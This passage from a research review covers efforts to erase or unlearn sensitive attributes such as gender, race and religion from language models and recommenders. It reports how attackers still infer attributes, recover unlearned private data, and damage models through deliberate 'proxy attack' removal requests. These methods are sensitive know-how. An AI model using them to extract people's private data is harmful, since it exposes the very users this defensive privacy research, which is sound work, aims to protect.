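For some purposes the estimate can stay, provided it doesn't affect decisions where it is irrelevant. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, could lose its stereotypes about occupations and still recognise race and gender from names. They gave the model lists of eight names or occupations and had it label each one. Before any edit, it gave 87.3% of names the right gender and 94.9% the right race.

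The researchers edited the model with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a representation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given word. Features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers; one might be nonzero only on technical terms, for example. Feature ablation sets chosen features to zero and converts the list back into a representation, which the model uses for the rest of its computation.

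The hard part is choosing the features. Attribution picks those with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, and correlation picks those whose activity most closely follows the demographic label. Shan and Mueller took the top 100 per layer by each method and also tried combinations. They measured bias by how far the model's labels for an occupation departed from an even split:

KL = Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*)/*R*(*c*)),

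where *P*(*c*) is the share of answers that give label *c* and *R*(*c*) is the share in an even split. An even split scores zero.

| Features removed | Change in accuracy on names | Change in occupational bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of names, by attribution | +0.8% | −6.1% |
| Race of names, by attribution | −2.1% | −34.2% |
| Race, features that both methods chose | little change | up by more than 95% in the worst case |
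| Race of occupations, by correlation | −14.5% | slight improvement |

If the model labelled 90% of nurses female, a 6.1% reduction in KL would lower that to 89%. If it assigned 90% of engineers to one of four races and split the rest evenly among the other three, a 34.2% reduction would lower the 90% to about 78%. Ablation therefore separated some of the model's biased use of race and gender from its recognition of them, more so for race, but most of the bias remained.

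The averages also combine changes in both directions. Removing the race features made the labels for engineers and cashiers more even, but made those for janitors and carpenters less even. For the level of education an occupation requires, measured against US labour statistics, the attribution method raised bias by 75.5% because the model answered "Bachelor's degree" for almost every occupation. The correlation method lowered bias by 30.7%. A developer could not have known in advance which method would work better for which attribute.

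Even complete success in this experiment would provide no privacy. The experiment was designed to preserve the model's ability to infer race and gender from a name, so anyone could still ask the model to do so.

Checking that the model no longer *uses* an attribute is difficult too, because a test of outputs can miss an effect inside the model. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured three open-weight models' internal estimates of a user's expertise. They averaged the representations of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences by self-described beginners, and used the resulting direction as a scale of expertise. They then added phrases such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to 2,000 questions about 20 occupations.

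Gender, race and income all moved the user's position on the scale. Gemma-2-2B, for example, placed White and Black users higher than Hispanic and Asian ones. The reading level of the answers varied with income, but mostly not with race or gender. But when Fuentes and Mueller lowered the user's position in a task where the models judged 111 CVs, Llama-3-8B's hiring rate fell from 95.3% to 41.2%, and Gemma-2-2B's from 49.6% to 24.8%.

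Reading level is a crude measure, since two answers at the same level can still give different advice. These models may therefore have treated users differently in ways that a better output test would catch. The users also stated their gender or race, so the models had to infer only the users' competence. A filter that stops a model from naming the user's gender would not stop it from inferring competence.

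### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing is more thorough because it applies the LEACE eraser to a language model's representations at every layer. An edit at one layer changes what all later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may not match the new representations. Belrose and colleagues therefore work through the model one layer at a time. They fit an eraser for the first layer, apply it, run the edited representations through that layer, fit the next eraser on the result, and continue to the last layer.

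They tested this on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, not on any personal attribute. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | Part of speech erased | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
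| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The last column is the score of a predictor that uses only how common each word is. LLaMA 7B lost almost half of its advantage over that predictor, and Pythia 12B ended up worse than it. Erasing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the damage came from what the eraser removed. The damage also depended on the method, as an older eraser that makes larger edits raised LLaMA 7B's score to 3.24.

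Erasing religion would probably harm next-word prediction much less than erasing part of speech. Part of speech helps predict nearly every next word, while religion matters in relatively few sentences. A yes-or-no attribute also takes up only one direction per layer, compared with 17 for the part-of-speech labels. Predictions would get worse mostly on text where religion is relevant, such as a question about prayer times, so an average over ordinary text could hide the damage. *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower concepts.

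### Whether later layers can rebuild what an edit removed

If LEACE erases an attribute at only one layer, the attribute may become linearly readable again at a later one. LEACE can leave nonlinear traces of the attribute, and because every layer of a language model performs nonlinear operations, a later layer could combine those traces into a number that a linear probe can read.

Attention, which combines information from different words, provides another route to the erased information. If a developer erases religion only from the representation of the last word in the Bradford post, any later layer can still draw on the clues in the representations of "fasting" and "Friday". Scrubbing partly blocks both routes because it edits the representation of every word at every layer, but a layer could still use nonlinear traces within its own computation before the next eraser acts.

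An experiment on BERT hints indirectly that a model may rebuild erased information. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at one layer at a time and measured how well BERT then filled in missing words. Erasing it before layer 8 had only mild effects, while erasing it at layer 11 hurt performance most, even though earlier work had found that probes read part of speech best in earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on the information mainly in layer 11. Rebuilding would produce the same pattern, because after an early edit many layers remain in which BERT could work out the part of speech again from neighbouring words.

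A direct test would erase an attribute at one layer, train a new probe at each later layer, and check whether probe accuracy recovers. It would also need a control that erases random directions. The scrubbing experiments measured text prediction instead, and Holmov and colleagues tested replacement rather than erasure, and only at a single layer. It remains unclear how much of a personal attribute a language model can rebuild after erasure.

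Scrubbing does offer a partial answer to the problem that users of an open-weight model can delete an eraser. LEACE has the form *Ex* + *c*, where *E* is a matrix and *c* a fixed list of numbers. If the model's next step multiplies the result by a weight matrix *M*, then

*M*(*Ex* + *c*) = (*ME*)*x* + *Mc*.

A developer could store *ME* and *Mc* in place of *M*, so that the released model has no separate eraser to remove. This would not help if the original weights were already public. Someone with the new weights could also train them further, and Belrose and colleagues leave open whether training would get around such a constraint by encoding the attribute nonlinearly.

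### The missing attributes

These experiments did not test religion, health or sexual orientation. Chen and colleagues covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Holmov and colleagues used gender, continent, education, political orientation and income, along with eight traits such as mood and trust in AI. Arora and colleagues include a religion field in their infoboxes, but the neurons they list are for gender. Shan and Mueller leave religion and age to future work. Race and political opinion are the only attributes in Article 9 of the GDPR that were tested, and the experiments on race concerned names or users who stated their race.

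Results for gender may not apply to other sensitive attributes. Gender affects pronouns and many other common words, so it is useful for a model to represent it prominently, whereas a clue to someone's religion or illness may appear only once in a long conversation.

Suitable data are also scarce. Role-played Muslims or diabetics would probably give themselves away in their choice of words, as the role-played pensioners did. Holmov and colleagues asked the model for its own guess, but that doesn't show whether the guess is right. Researchers could instead follow the study that paired people's ChatGPT histories with a personality test, by asking volunteers to state their religion or health in a questionnaire and then testing an eraser on their real conversations.

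## Experiments on unlearning attributes in recommender systems

Attribute unlearning is easier to test in recommender systems than in chatbots. Several public collections of film ratings and listening records include each user's gender and age, so researchers can check an attacker's guesses. A recommender also keeps a list of numbers for each user (the user vector), which is an obvious place for developers to edit.

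Most of the recommenders in these experiments use collaborative filtering, which suggests things that people with similar habits have liked. The system keeps a vector for every user and every film. In the simplest version, a film's score is the dot product of the two vectors. For a user with vector (2, −1), a film with vector (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and a film with vector (−1, 1) scores −3. Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them until the films each user has watched tend to outscore the films they haven't.

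Users who watch the same films end up with similar vectors. If men and women in the data watch different films on average, their vectors will also differ on average, even though gender plays no part in computing them. An attacker who knows some users' gender can train a probe to find that difference.

When a user asks a company to forget a rating, the surest method is to delete it and retrain the model from scratch. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Making Users Indistinguishable*, point out that this doesn't work for gender, because the training data contain no gender column to delete. Retraining on the same ratings would reproduce the patterns that reveal gender. A company could delete the most revealing ratings, but those are also evidence of what the user likes.

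### Matching two groups of users

Li and colleagues instead edit the user vectors after training, without access to the ratings. They look for new vectors *θ* that minimise

*L*(*θ*) = *ℓ*ᵤ(*θ*) + *α* ‖*θ* − *θ*\*‖².

The first term, the distinguishability loss, measures how easy the groups are to tell apart. The second adds up the squared changes from the original vectors *θ*\*, since small changes should do little harm to the recommendations. The number *α* sets the balance between the two terms.

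They tried two versions of the first term. The pair loss adds up the squared distances between every woman's vector and every man's:

*ℓ*ᵤ = Σ ‖*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ‖², for every woman *i* and man *j*.

The group loss compares the two groups as a whole, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, a close relative of the HSIC that some concept erasers use. It gives each pair of users a similarity of exp(−‖*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ‖²/2*σ*²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, with *σ* setting how quickly it falls. If *K* is the average similarity over a set of pairs, then

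*ℓ*ᵤ = *K*(women, women) + *K*(men, men) − 2*K*(women, men).

This is zero when the two groups have the same spread of vectors, even if individual users differ. The table shows two women and two men whose vectors each contain a single number, with *σ* = 2.

| | Women | Men | Pair loss | Group loss | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3 | 5, 7 | 72 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Each group shifted by 2 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
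| Everyone at the average | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The pair loss keeps falling until all users have the same vector, which leaves the recommender unable to distinguish their tastes. The group loss is already zero after the shift, which changes the vectors less and preserves the differences between users within each group.

### A defence that fooled only one attacker

Li and colleagues tested both versions on two collections of film ratings, MovieLens 100K (943 users) and MovieLens 1M (6,040 users), and on music-listening records from 19,972 users. The recommenders were NMF, which passes the user and item vectors through a neural network, and LightGCN, which also blends in the vectors of items the user has chosen. They trained two attack models, a small neural network and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), on the vectors and gender of 10% of users, then used them to predict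 the gender of the rest.

The pair loss reduced the neural network's AUROC to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is about chance. But XGBoost scored between 0.97 and 1.00, up from 0.64 to 0.73 before the defence. The loss had concentrated each gender's values in a narrow range, and the two ranges were slightly apart. If all the women are at 3.99 and all the men at 4.01, a decision tree can separate them with the rule "above 4". The neural network had a penalty on large weights, which probably stopped it from magnifying such a small gap. A company that tested the defence only with the neural network would have released vectors that revealed almost everyone's gender.

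The group loss did much better, with both attackers scoring between 0.50 and 0.54 on every dataset. But the results were less consistent when the researchers reran the experiments for *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the neural network's AUROC in the rerun.

| Recommender and data | No defence | Group loss after training | Retrained with group loss | Adversarial training |
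|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF, MovieLens 100K | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| NMF, MovieLens 1M | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| NMF, music | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens 100K | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens 1M | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| LightGCN, music | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

For LightGCN on MovieLens 1M, the group loss removed less than a third of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the rerun, compared with nearly all of it in the first experiment. The report of the rerun gives no reason for the difference.

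Several scores are well below 0.5, which would help an attacker who reversed every guess. This is possibly because the defence matches the groups across all users. If the women whose gender the attacker knows have slightly higher values than average, the remaining women must have slightly lower ones, so a rule learned on the first set tends to guess wrong on the second. The low scores may be partly a side effect of the test, but an attacker who knew about the matching could exploit them.

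Retraining did help when the researchers added the group loss to the training objective, and in the rerun it protected more evenly than editing the vectors afterwards. Adversarial training, which trains the recommender against a simulated attacker, was the least reliable defence. In one case it made gender easier to infer than it was with no defence.

Editing finished vectors is much faster, though. For LightGCN on the music data, it took 49 seconds in the rerun, while retraining with the group loss took about 40 hours and adversarial training took 53 hours. The gap was smaller in the first experiment, which used different hardware. Editing took two and a half minutes there, and the other two methods took 50 and 58 minutes, respectively.

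### Keeping the recommendations good

The usual test of a recommender hides one item that each user chose and checks where the system ranks it. NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten) then gives the user a score of

1/log₂(1 + rank)

if the hidden item is in the top ten, and zero otherwise. First place scores 1, third place 0.5 and seventh place 0.33, and the final figure is the average over all users. In the rerun, the group loss lowered NDCG@10 by between 0.2% and 4.2%.

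Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, improved the method in two ways. For attributes with more than two values, such as country, they compare each group with the whole population instead of with every other group. They also replace the penalty on changes to the vectors, because a small change can reorder someone's recommendations while a large one leaves them alone. When they added random noise to the vectors, the size of the change was only weakly correlated with how much the top ten changed (0.26, ignoring the sign). Their new penalty looks at the list itself. For each user's original top 20 items, it adds

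max(0, score of the next item − score of this item + margin)

for each neighbouring pair, which is zero only if the original order survives with some room to spare. A similar term keeps items from outside the list below those on it. The correlation with actual changes to the top ten was much stronger (0.77).

The next table shows how accurately an attacker's neural network predicted four attributes from NMF's vectors. This attacker was better informed and knew the attribute for 80% of users. The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of each group's accuracy, so random guessing scores 50% for two groups and 12.5% for eight.

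| Attribute | Guessing | No defence | New method | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (MovieLens 1M) | 50% | 76.0% | 50.4% | 55.5% |
| Age, three bands (MovieLens 1M) | 33.3% | 60.6% | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| Country, eight groups (music) | 12.5% | 42.6% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Anonymised two-value attribute (short videos) | 50% | 82.4% | 55.9% | 59.9% |

On average across all tests, NDCG fell by 1.9% with the new method, 4.9% with the old penalty and 6.3% with adversarial training. Retraining with the group loss lowered it by 1.8%.

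Article 9 of the GDPR does not protect these attributes, except possibly the anonymised ones, whose meaning the video company Kuaishou did not publish. To hide users' religion with this method, a company would need to know each user's religion, because the loss moves each user's vector according to that user's group. With an eraser that applies the same formula to everyone, the company could label only a sample of users.

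### Several attributes at once

Users may want to hide gender, age and occupation together. If a developer removes them one after another, removing the second can bring back traces of the first. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, proposed a two-step method for this problem. The first step makes a separate copy of all the user vectors for each attribute and edits that copy to minimise an estimate of the information it carries about the attribute, without moving it more than a set distance from the original. The second step combines the copies into a weighted average,

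*U* = *α*₁*U*₁ + *α*₂*U*₂ + … + *α*ₖ*U*ₖ,

with positive weights that add up to 1. Only the weights change in this step, and they take the values that minimise the estimated information about all the attributes together.

The developer has little to redo when users change their requests. If users later ask to hide occupation too, the developer makes one more copy and recalculates the weights. If they drop a request, the developer only recalculates the weights. Yu and colleagues found that hiding several attributes took only slightly longer than hiding one, because the copies can be made in parallel.

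It is less clear why averaging the two copies should hide both attributes. The copy without gender may still reveal age, and the copy without age may still reveal gender. If men and women differ by 4 in the copy without age and not at all in the copy without gender, an equal average still leaves a difference of 2.

The theorem that Yu and colleagues offer as a guarantee limits only how much worse the two-step result can be than editing all the attributes jointly, so it doesn't show that either result leaks little. The limit is also loose. If the method isn't allowed to move the vectors at all, both approaches give identical results, but the formula still permits a gap between them. The experiments are better evidence. This table shows balanced accuracy on MovieLens 1M, averaged across gender, age (three bands) and occupation (21 categories), with NDCG@10 (multiplied by 100) in brackets. Guessing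 would average about 29%.

| Defence | NCF | LightGCN | MultVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% (4.1) | 48.3% (4.6) | 49.4% (4.4) |
| Chen and colleagues' method, one attribute at a time | 42.2% (4.1) | 43.9% (3.0) | 45.4% (4.0) |
| Adversarial training | 44.3% (4.0) | 39.7% (2.2) | 26.3% (2.3) |
| LEGO | 41.6% (4.0) | 39.0% (4.5) | 39.6% (4.4) |

NCF is closely related to NMF, while MultVAE uses a neural network to compute each user's vector from their history. LEGO kept the recommendations almost intact, but the attacker kept about half of its original advantage over guessing. LEGO did better on the smaller MovieLens collection, where attack accuracy fell to between 28% and 32%.

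In a separate test with LightGCN, LEGO protected gender less well when it also hid occupation. The attacker's accuracy on gender fell from 71.3% to 51.2%, close to guessing, when LEGO hid only gender, but to 55.1% when it hid both attributes. Hiding only occupation hardly protected gender, with accuracy at 70.7%.

### New attackers, recommended items and new clicks

The group loss doesn't depend on a particular attacker, so it should work better than adversarial training against unfamiliar attackers. Chen and colleagues tested this on MovieLens 1M with eight other kinds of classifier, including XGBoost, and with neural networks of one to four layers. The attackers' balanced accuracy on gender stayed between 46% and 52%, compared with 53% to 56% after adversarial training. This is good evidence for that setup, but the rerun shows that the same approach can fail with other settings.

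LEGO has not had a comparable test. Yu and colleagues used a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units to estimate the remaining information, and they measured success with an attacker of the same design. Trying a different type of attacker would have been an obvious check after XGBoost succeeded against the pair loss.

None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could infer gender from the recommended items. Chen and colleagues explicitly chose to attack the users' vectors instead. But an outsider is more likely to see someone's recommendations than their vector. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which attackers accurately inferred private attributes from recommendations.

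The new penalty makes this gap more serious because it is designed to preserve each user's top 20. If those lists revealed gender before unlearning and stay the same, they will still reveal it afterwards. And if the system computes the lists from the user vectors alone, the vectors must still contain that information too, whatever the probes found. Full protection would have to change the lists wherever they reveal gender. The small fall in NDCG doesn't show whether this happened, since a list can change a lot while the one hidden item keeps its rank. Training a classifier to predict gender from the recommended items before and after unlearning would show whether the lists still reveal it.

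The experiments also did not test what happens when the recommender learns from new clicks. Yu and colleagues use "dynamic" to describe changes in which attributes must be hidden, not changes in the data. Ordinary training would probably put the attribute back into the vectors, because it fits them to what each person watches, and viewing habits still differ by gender. A company could repeat the unlearning after every update, which would take under a minute each time. Or it could keep the defence in the training objective, as Feng and colleagues do. Their method pulls the groups towards a common centre during training and recalculates that centre at intervals.

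Repeated unlearning also carries the risk that attackers will exploit the difference between a model before and after unlearning, as Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning*. In the example with four users, every woman moved up by 2 and every man moved down by 2, so someone with both versions of the model could infer each person's gender from the direction of the change. The survey also notes that current post-training methods work only on all users at once, so a company can't yet offer this kind of unlearning to individuals on request.

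## Experiments on unlearning in language models

Developers can edit the vector that a recommender stores for each user. A language model has no such vector for whoever wrote the Bradford post, which it may be processing for the first time, so unlearning changes the model's weights instead.

### How unlearning works

The developer needs two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as questions and answers about someone's home address. The retain set contains samples of what it should keep. In the general form that Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, give, training looks for weights *θ* that minimise

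*F*(*θ*) + *γR*(*θ*).

*F* falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, *R* rises as it gets worse on the retain set, and *γ* sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in *F*.

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Training normally raises the probability *p* that the model gives the listed answer *y* to a question *x*. Gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

*F* = average of log *p*(*y* given *x*) over the forget set.

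The logarithm has no lower limit, so the method never runs out of reasons to change the weights, even after the answer has become vanishingly rare. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) fixes this by comparing *p* with *p*₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer:

*F* = average of (2/*β*) log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*).

This can't fall below zero. The number *β* controls how soon the pressure eases. The table uses *β* = 1 and follows one answer that the original model gave half the time.

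| Probability of the answer | Gradient ascent term | NPO term |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 1.39 |
| 5% | −3.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.5% | −5.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.05% | −7.60 | 0.002 |

Each tenfold drop earns gradient ascent another 2.3 points, while NPO soon has almost nothing left to gain.

Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal numbers instead of its answers. It picks one layer and a random direction *u*, then trains the model so that text from the forget set produces a representation *h* close to a multiple *c* of that direction. Text from the retain set should keep its original representation *h*₀:

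*F* = average of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² over the forget set,

*R* = average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² over the retain set.

Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve "unlearning" for methods whose result is close to a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. By that standard, gradient ascent, NPO and RMU don't qualify, because the first two suppress outputs and RMU scrambles representations. The objection is partly about terminology, but it also provides a test, since a correctly unlearned model should be able to do anything the retrained model can.

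### What the forget set would contain

It is easy to list what a model should forget so that it can't reveal a home address, but much harder to list what it should forget so that it can't infer someone's religion from a post about a team lunch.

A developer could make the model unlearn a list of people and their religions, but the model probably has no memory of the Bradford author to remove. *Confess What You Know* (2026) warns that unlearning facts a model never learned changes its weights without benefit and can make it substantially less useful in general.

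Listing the general facts behind the inference for unlearning would be more relevant, but the list would have to include the link between weeks of fasting until sunset and Islam, the link between Friday absences and congregational prayer, and what the model has learned about the city's population. Without these facts, the model could no longer explain to a manager why a noon lunch in Ramadan is a bad idea, or help someone who is fasting ask a pharmacist the right questions about their tablets. Another author might also mention a different clue, such as a prayer mat, that the list doesn't cover.

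The third possibility is to collect posts, attach the question "What is the author's religion?" and mark the correct answers as what the model should forget. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 180 papers, note that researchers usually turn abstract targets such as biases and capabilities into samples like these. Such a forget set would be easy to build, but training on it might only teach the model to avoid a particular answer to a particular question, which is close to refusal training. The model might still infer the author's religion and use it, for example by suggesting halal restaurants for the farewell dinner.

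Yoon, Jun and No use "derived capability" for a skill that a model learns in training and can apply beyond the examples it learned from. Inferring a person's religion is such a skill. Under the retraining standard, a developer might have to leave out most of what people have written about religious life to retrain a model without it.

No published experiment appears to have tried to unlearn attribute inference itself in a language model, though a few have come close. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) used models trained to guess whether the writer of a comment was young or old, or had a low or high income. It tested how thoroughly unlearning erased particular training comments, but a model can forget some comments and still guess the ages of other writers. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and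 colleagues (2026) worked on models that infer where someone took a photo. Their system estimates how precise an answer the scene warrants and steers the model's representations towards that level of detail as it writes. This controls what the model discloses but removes nothing from its weights.

Other researchers have tried to remove a whole ability. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) reports nearly perfect removal of skills in maths, code and particular languages, with negligible loss elsewhere. The more successful of its two methods relies on requests that need a given skill clustering together inside the model. That suits requests where the skill needed is obvious, such as maths problems, but nothing in a request for a restaurant shows that the answer will depend on the user's religion.

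Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. They swap the model's internal activity between the two to find which components matter, and estimate the directions in which the pair's representations differ. Then they remove the part of those directions that isn't needed for ordinary tasks, and finish with restricted training. On multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, fell from 62.1% to 38.9%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model lost about five eighths of its advantage over guessing. It kept 95.8% of its performance on general benchmarks. Changing 1% of the weights achieved most of the effect, although enough further training partly restored the knowledge.

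This is the most encouraging result for unlearning inferences, but the analogy is weak. Knowledge of pathogens has its own vocabulary and literature, whereas inferring a personal attribute can require the same knowledge as a harmless task. For the Bradford post, answering "What is the author's religion?" well depends on understanding the fast, but so does answering a harmless question such as "When could the author come to lunch?" The difference between the model's representations of the two questions may reflect little more than their wording.

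### Recovering what a model has unlearned

Most of the evidence is about private facts that a model has memorised, which should be easier to remove than an ability to infer attributes. A person's social insurance number, for example, isn't implied by anything else in the model. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can work out one person's number from another's, or from a birthday.

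Hu and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They trained a language model on 6,400 questions and answers until it had memorised these details, then tried to remove some of them with five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. After one version of gradient ascent, the model typically answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense. Acting as auditors with full access to the weights, the researchers still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that were meant to have been removed.

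The auditors succeeded because the training had overshot, making the correct characters so improbable that they could be identified by their low probability. Similarly, a yes-or-no probe that is usually wrong reveals the right answer. The 97% figure is the worst case that Hu and colleagues highlight. An ordinary chatbot user has no access to the numbers the auditors used, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. Hu and colleagues also describe their recovery technique as simple and far from optimal.

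In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 unlearning approaches on contact details from the Enron emails (about 500,000 messages that US regulators made public) and on the birth dates and birthplaces of fictitious authors. They tested each unlearned model with direct questions, with example answers in the prompt, and after further training on a few samples. They also assumed, realistically, that a developer can list only part of the private data a model has learned, and measured how unlearning that part affected the rest.

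Most methods mainly changed the last few layers. The private data remained in the middle layers, and further training easily restored it. *PrivUn* calls this shallow forgetting. Forgetting also spread to data that was not listed for removal, but in a pattern that no outsider would predict. The spread correlated strongly (0.73) with how similarly two pieces of data change the weights during training, weakly (0.36) with how similar their representations are, and not at all (−0.04) with who had emailed whom.

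Both findings suggested improvements. Unlearning only a tenth of the private data, chosen by its effect on the weights, limited recovery after further training to 32%. Intervening at several layers limited it to 30% and damaged the model less than RMU did. Even with these improved methods, someone who can retrain the model could still recover nearly a third of the data.

Sensitive attributes may be harder to remove than contact details because many people have the same attributes. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested unlearning in models that process both images and text, and counted a fact as recovered if any of several routes led to it.

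| Fact about the "forgotten" person | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Gender | 100% |
| Medication | 98.7% |
| Nationality | 82.7% |
| Date of birth | 41.3% |
| Address | 32.0% |
| ID number | 30.7% |

How well a model unlearns an attribute is related to how often the answer recurs across people, not to how sensitive it is. A model can completely forget an ID number, but it can't forget the name of a common medicine while the retain set still mentions other people who take it. Part of the difference between attributes must be luck, since a few guesses at someone's gender will usually include the right one, but luck explains much less of the result for medication. Some models that no longer named a person's attribute could still name the person when given the attribute.

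Unlearned information can sometimes be recovered without access to the weights. In *Leak@k* (2025), researchers asked unlearned models the same questions many times with ordinary random sampling, and almost every unlearning method leaked. If an answer appears 2% of the time, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The same paper proposes a method, RULE, that leaked nothing about the fictitious authors over a large number of samples.

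Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, changed only the prompts. They found that unlearning often works by breaking the model's reliance on a few important words in a question, and that drawing its attention back to those words could bring back the answer. Across six methods, this recovered an average of 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books.

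### Rebuilding a fact from its neighbours

A model may also infer an unlearned fact from facts it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter books. A model that has unlearned that they are siblings can still infer it from the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

Their method, DUMIC, looks for such chains of facts and cuts them. A chain is only as strong as its weakest fact, so the confidence of a chain *P* is

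*C*(*P*) = the lowest confidence among the facts in *P*.

Forgetting counts as deep when the model's confidence in the target, and in every chain that leads to it, is below a set threshold. To do the least damage, DUMIC weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, then removes the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks all the chains.

| Supporting fact | Confidence (illustrative) |
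|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.90 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.70 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.95 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.60 |

The minimum cut here removes the two facts about Ginny, which have a total weight of 1.30. The model then forgets that Ron and Ginny are siblings, but also who Ginny's parents are. Wang, Niu and colleagues tested two open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters and found that a target fact could still be reliably deduced when only that fact was removed. Cutting the chains of facts that led to the target made it harder to deduce, and the models didn't become drastically less useful, as they did when every supporting fact was deleted.

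Of all this research, the work on DUMIC is closest in structure to attribute inference, but the two differ in what can be removed. In the Bradford case, the fact that the author fasts until sunset is in the post, so changing the model's weights can't delete it. Unlearning could only remove the general link between such a fast and Islam. A capable model would assign that link a very high probability, so it would rank as hard to remove on DUMIC's scale.

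A model can also infer a name from attributes. In an example from *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), models trained with several unlearning methods still identified a forgotten author from a combination of characteristics. A model trained with EASE, the paper's own method, gave a different name. That protects the author, but with real people the name could belong to somebody else.

### What the reasoning gives away

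Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* tested what happens when unlearning targets only the answers, by applying RMU to a reasoning model and asking it questions about hazardous subjects. The model's final answers got much worse. But when another model graded the reasoning, 19.7% of the traces still added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or supported the right one.

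Neither forcing the model to skip its reasoning nor penalising words such as "wait" solved the problem. The researchers' method, R²MU, also applies the misdirection to the reasoning, and trains the model on worked examples to preserve its general skill. In their tests, it significantly reduced the leakage.

The experiments didn't test personal attributes, but a model could decline to name the Bradford author's religion after listing the fast, the Friday absences and the city in its reasoning. A user who could see that reasoning could probably work out the religion. Hiding it would keep those clues from the user, but the model would still make the inference.

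### What else the model loses

In the same study, both RMU and NPO damaged the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model, which became considerably worse at competition maths and graduate-level science questions. After NPO, the model scored zero on all three benchmarks, even though NPO was designed to be gentler than gradient ascent. Zhang, Qian and colleagues attribute such collapses to unlearning methods penalising every word of a listed answer, including common words that the model needs everywhere else.

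Unlearning can also cause narrower losses that are easier to miss. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied its effects on subjects that were not meant to be forgotten. A model has to represent more things than it has independent directions, so the representations of unrelated people, brands, groups or illnesses can overlap. When they do, removing one damages the others. A model that has successfully unlearned its target may therefore describe a demographic group inaccurately or give wrong answers about a medical concept.

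The damage is hard to notice because the model still answers fluently, and the provider's checks normally cover only the subjects in the request. Li, Zhu and colleagues use the term "proxy attack" for cases where someone files legitimate removal requests in order to cause this damage. The attack worked in three areas of knowledge and on two families of models, and left unrelated knowledge mostly intact. Their defence estimates which protected subjects are at risk before the unlearning, then repairs the model's knowledge of them afterwards. It restored most of the lost knowledge while keeping the requested subjects suppressed, but the provider has to list the protected subjects first.

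Any plan to unlearn religion or health would put knowledge about religious groups and illnesses most at risk. The people the plan is meant to protect are the most likely to need correct answers about these subjects.

### More selective methods

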